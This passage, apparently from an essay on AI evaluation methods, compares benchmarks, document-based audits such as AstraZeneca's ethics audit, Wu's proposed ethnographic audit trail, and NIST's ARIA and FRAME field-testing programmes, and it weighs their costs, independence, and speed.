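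The table imagines each method applied to the diplomatic foundation's chatbot, which answers questions about conference speeches.

| Method | What the evaluator could establish | What would still need fieldwork |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How often the chatbot answers 500 fixed questions correctly | Whether diplomats ask questions like these |
| Input-output audit | Whether it makes more mistakes about small states than large ones | Why nobody noticed the difference during development |
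| Document-based audit | Whether the laboratory has a rule for checking answers, and who approved it | Whether staff follow the rule on a busy day |

Fieldwork can't replace the other methods, because an observer would see too few answers to estimate the chatbot's error rate.

### Fairness at AstraZeneca

The pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca commissioned a document-based audit in late 2021. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the preparations and the audit for 12 months, sitting in on meetings and interviewing 18 people. The company had published five ethics principles in November 2020, and an internal compliance document turned each into more concrete statements. Under "fair", the company said it would try to use robust, inclusive datasets and would treat people and communities fairly and equitably in the design, process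 and outcomes of its AI systems. AstraZeneca wrote both statements itself and so set the standard for its own audit, although Wu credits the auditor with them.

The statement about datasets led the auditors to ask specifically how project teams had collected, cleaned and processed their data. They found that one participant did not know what data an outside partner had used and had tried without success to get access to it. If the auditors had asked only whether the company valued fairness, they would probably have heard that it did.

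The statement about treating people fairly is much less useful, because it repeats the word it is supposed to explain. An auditor would still have to choose a definition of fairness, and definitions can conflict. Suppose an AI system selects patients for a clinical trial, and 60% of one group but only 40% of another pass the medical threshold. The company can't both admit everyone who passes and admit equal shares of the two groups.

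Wu rightly warns that auditors who start from fixed values may overlook risks that those values don't cover. But AstraZeneca's auditors were less rigid than this suggests. They asked open questions, and one auditor told Mökander and Floridi that the richest information came from following up the answers.

A more serious limit was that the auditors did not review code, datasets or model outputs in detail. They could check whether AstraZeneca had a procedure for choosing inclusive data, but not whether any system treated patients fairly. The company also had no complete list of its AI systems, and the auditors depended on the business to choose projects for close review. One manager insisted that their team did no AI projects, only standard statistics. A fieldworker could have spent a week with that team and seen what decisions its software made.

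### The ethnographic audit trail

An audit trail is a dated log of the steps in a system's development. Aircraft designers keep such logs, and programmers get one from Git, but automatic logs record mostly what changed and little about why. Wu therefore proposes an ethnographic audit trail, kept by social researchers or ethicists working inside the laboratory rather than by developers. They would attend meetings, help with tasks and record how the team reached its decisions, including which options it rejected and what determined the final choice.

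An auditor could later use the entries as evidence when checking the finished system against the organisation's principles. Ethicists could use them to clarify a vague principle or add one for a risk that nobody had foreseen. The observer would also present findings to the developers during the work, hoping they would think more about the consequences of their choices.

The following entry is invented. It concerns a city council's chatbot for questions about housing benefit.

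| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Date and sources | 14 March. Notes from the project meeting, test results, and a change to the settings that afternoon |
| Decision | Launch the chatbot in English only |
| Alternatives | Add Somali and Polish by machine translation, or delay the launch by six weeks so that translators could check the answers |
| People consulted | The product manager, two developers and, by telephone, one benefits adviser. Nobody asked a Somali or Polish speaker |
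| Reason given | The chatbot got 29 of 40 test questions right in translation, against 35 in English. The product manager also mentioned three times that the council would pay only if the launch took place by 31 March |
| Observer's interpretation | The test results ruled out machine translation, and the payment date ruled out a delay |
| Later consequence | Added 20 June. Calls from Somali speakers have risen from about 10 a week to 25. The council also changed its application form in May, so the chatbot may not be the cause |

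The Git history would contain only the changed setting, and an English-language benchmark would not show that the team had considered other languages. If an auditor interviewed the product manager a year later, the manager might remember the test results, which sound like a better reason than the payment date. With the entry, the auditor could ask for the contract and compare the number of calls before and after the form changed.

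Wu admits that nobody has tested the proposal. Software can log every changed line, but no observer could explain them all, so the observer needs enough technical experience to recognise the important ones. In the invented case, an observer without that experience would notice an argument about languages but might miss a small change to how the chatbot searches the council's rules. Technical skill also affects access. Wu got into the foundation's laboratory partly by being able to code a little, and found that people with more programming skill could see more of the work. Because the method costs more than standard metrics and its results are harder to compare, Wu recommends it mainly for new, fast-moving or high-stakes uses, such as health and humanitarian aid.

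### Problems inside a company

Staff may behave differently when someone is writing down their decisions. At AstraZeneca, the approaching audit prompted managers to talk to their teams about the ethics principles, and some interviewees worried that preparing for it took up too much attention. Wu wants the observer to influence the team, which makes the trail poor evidence about teams that have no observer. This matters less in an audit of the system the team is building, because the decisions observed are the ones that shaped that system. A bigger risk is that people will settle awkward questions in private messages before the meeting. If many important code changes have no entry in the trail, the team is probably making decisions elsewhere.

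Confidentiality is harder to deal with. Mökander and Floridi took notes instead of recording interviews and signed a separate non-disclosure agreement with the auditor. An audit trail would be more sensitive than most research notes because it would show who objected to a decision and who overruled them. If the system later harmed someone, that person's lawyers would want to see the trail. The company's lawyers would foresee this and might press for vague entries. The company and the observer should at least agree beforehand who may read the entries, and let staff add corrections without deleting anything.

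The cost of an observer depends on how many hours they attend. AstraZeneca's audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, even without technical tests. An observer who spent 40 hours a week with one team for 46 weeks would need 1,840 hours, almost as many as the audit. Szymanski observed the InstructAI team for about six hours a week. At that rate, 46 weeks would take 276 hours, plus time for writing up. A part-time observer would miss many informal conversations, but could attend the meetings where the team chooses data or approves a release. Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate that a software fault can cost up to 15 times as much to fix in testing as in design. An observer who caught a few serious faults early might therefore save enough money to cover the cost of the observation, but nobody has shown that observers do this.

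Independence is a problem even in the research behind the proposal. Wu was a paid intern at the foundation, although the study was for a university thesis. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, and members of its data office helped write *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), a follow-up that draws on two years of observation at the company. Researchers can disclose such ties and let readers take them into account. An auditor needs to be more independent, because other people may rely on the verdict without reading the details. If an observer advises the team, somebody else should carry out the audit. The observer's pay also should not depend on the project's managers.

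Comparing firms would be difficult because observers notice different things. A firm with 40 recorded disagreements may also be more open than one with four, rather than worse run. Mökander and Floridi recommend using the same compliance checks across a company while adapting open-ended questions about risk to each business area. Audit trails could work similarly, with every observer answering a few identical questions, such as who can stop a release and whether anyone has done so, and otherwise recording whatever seemed important. A regulator could then compare how firms make decisions, but not how safe their systems are.

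### Field tests with users

In *Reality Check*, a position paper published in May 2025, Schwartz and colleagues call for evaluators to study what happens when people use AI systems repeatedly over days or weeks. The paper reports no field test but proposes tests in which hundreds or thousands of people talk to a system and describe what they did afterwards. Evaluators would use random assignment and combine these accounts with logs and surveys. Developers would find it hard to train a model for such a test because nobody can predict what thousands of people will type. But the tests would take place in a simulated environment under partly controlled conditions, so they would resemble a large user study more than ethnography.

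The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has completed a small programme of this kind, called ARIA 0.1. According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, five organisations submitted seven applications across three tasks: planning travel, planning meals and discussing television series without giving away the plot. NIST (2025) reports that the evaluators ran scripted prompts on the applications, asked red teamers to make them break their rules, and asked field testers to use them for ordinary purposes. The testers filled in questionnaires, and seven annotators labelled 508 conversations.

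*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three applications, drawing on the reactions of 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application is unreliable or unfit for its purpose.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall (highest of the three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
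| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The applications used different models for different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank them, but it does show that the kind of test mattered. The television guide scored best on scripted prompts and worst with ordinary users, while the meal planner did the reverse. The overall score also depends on how the evaluators combined the three test scores. They took the highest, but averaging them would have given the meal planner 4.16.

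Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may have handled isolated automated prompts badly, or the scripted prompts may not have resembled real use. The last explanation is plausible because field testers asked about meals they might want to eat, while all eight scripted prompts belonged to a sequence about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including a request for them "the more raw, the better".

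There is also some evidence that users missed faults. Annotators gave the meal planner's field conversations a worse score (3.56) than the users did (2.03), although the two groups answered different questions. The samples were small and the pilot's scores had no uncertainty estimates, so none of the explanations is secure. An observer could have seen whether testers noticed an unsuitable ingredient. In the questionnaire, testers said how likely they were to prepare the meal, which is weaker evidence than seeing what they cooked. NIST itself described the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions".

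Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe plans for a more ambitious programme called FRAME, which has no results yet. Large panels would work through realistic tasks online and report where they ignored the AI system, worked around it or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same tasks, and people and a language model would each label the material from the panels and the scripts. Using the same tasks improves on ARIA's design, because differences between the panel and script results could no longer come from differences in the tasks.

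FRAME would also spread the cost of recruiting people across many organisations. It would recreate workplaces with suitable participants, such as qualified nurses, so companies would not have to share internal data. But a recreated hospital ward leaves out the real ward's manager and staff shortage. A panel might show that nurses distrust a tool, while an observer on the real ward would see them use it anyway because the manager checks. Schwartz and Waters themselves cite a workplace study in which observers found that generative AI had added to employees' work, although capability scores alone might have led managers to expect it to save time.

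Schwartz and Waters also helped write *Reality Check* and plan ARIA, so the three projects are not independent endorsements of field testing. Sponsors will pay for FRAME's trials, although its host university is supposed to control the methods and publication.

### The objection from speed

Developers may replace a model several times before a fieldworker publishes anything about it. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that people commonly see this kind of work as slow and expensive compared with benchmarking. ARIA's plan, for example, dates from 2024, and NIST published the full report in November 2025. Anyone choosing a meal planner that month would have learned little about the newest models from the scores.

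Defenders of fieldwork can reply that organisations change more slowly than models. AstraZeneca took over six months to write its principles and another year to embed them across the business. When the auditors arrived, staff in some parts of the company still had not heard of the compliance document. If staff can't see a supplier's training data, that problem will probably outlast several versions of the supplier's model.

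This reply is convincing for contracts, approval procedures and chains of command, but weaker for habits that depend on what a model can do. Programmers who read every line because their coding agent often makes mistakes may stop within weeks of getting a better one, and a study of how they review code would then be out of date too.

Evaluators can also make fieldwork faster. An observer who keeps an audit trail like Wu's can write an entry on the day of a decision and discuss it with the team the next morning, long before publishing an article. Schwartz and Waters expect permanent panels and shared tasks to let them repeat tests on a regular schedule, as pollsters do, but they have not yet shown that this works.

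For now, it makes sense to rerun scripted tests with every new model and to send fieldworkers back when the system gets a new purpose, new users or a new approval procedure. They should also return after test scores improve by a large amount, because staff may have stopped checking work they used to read carefully.
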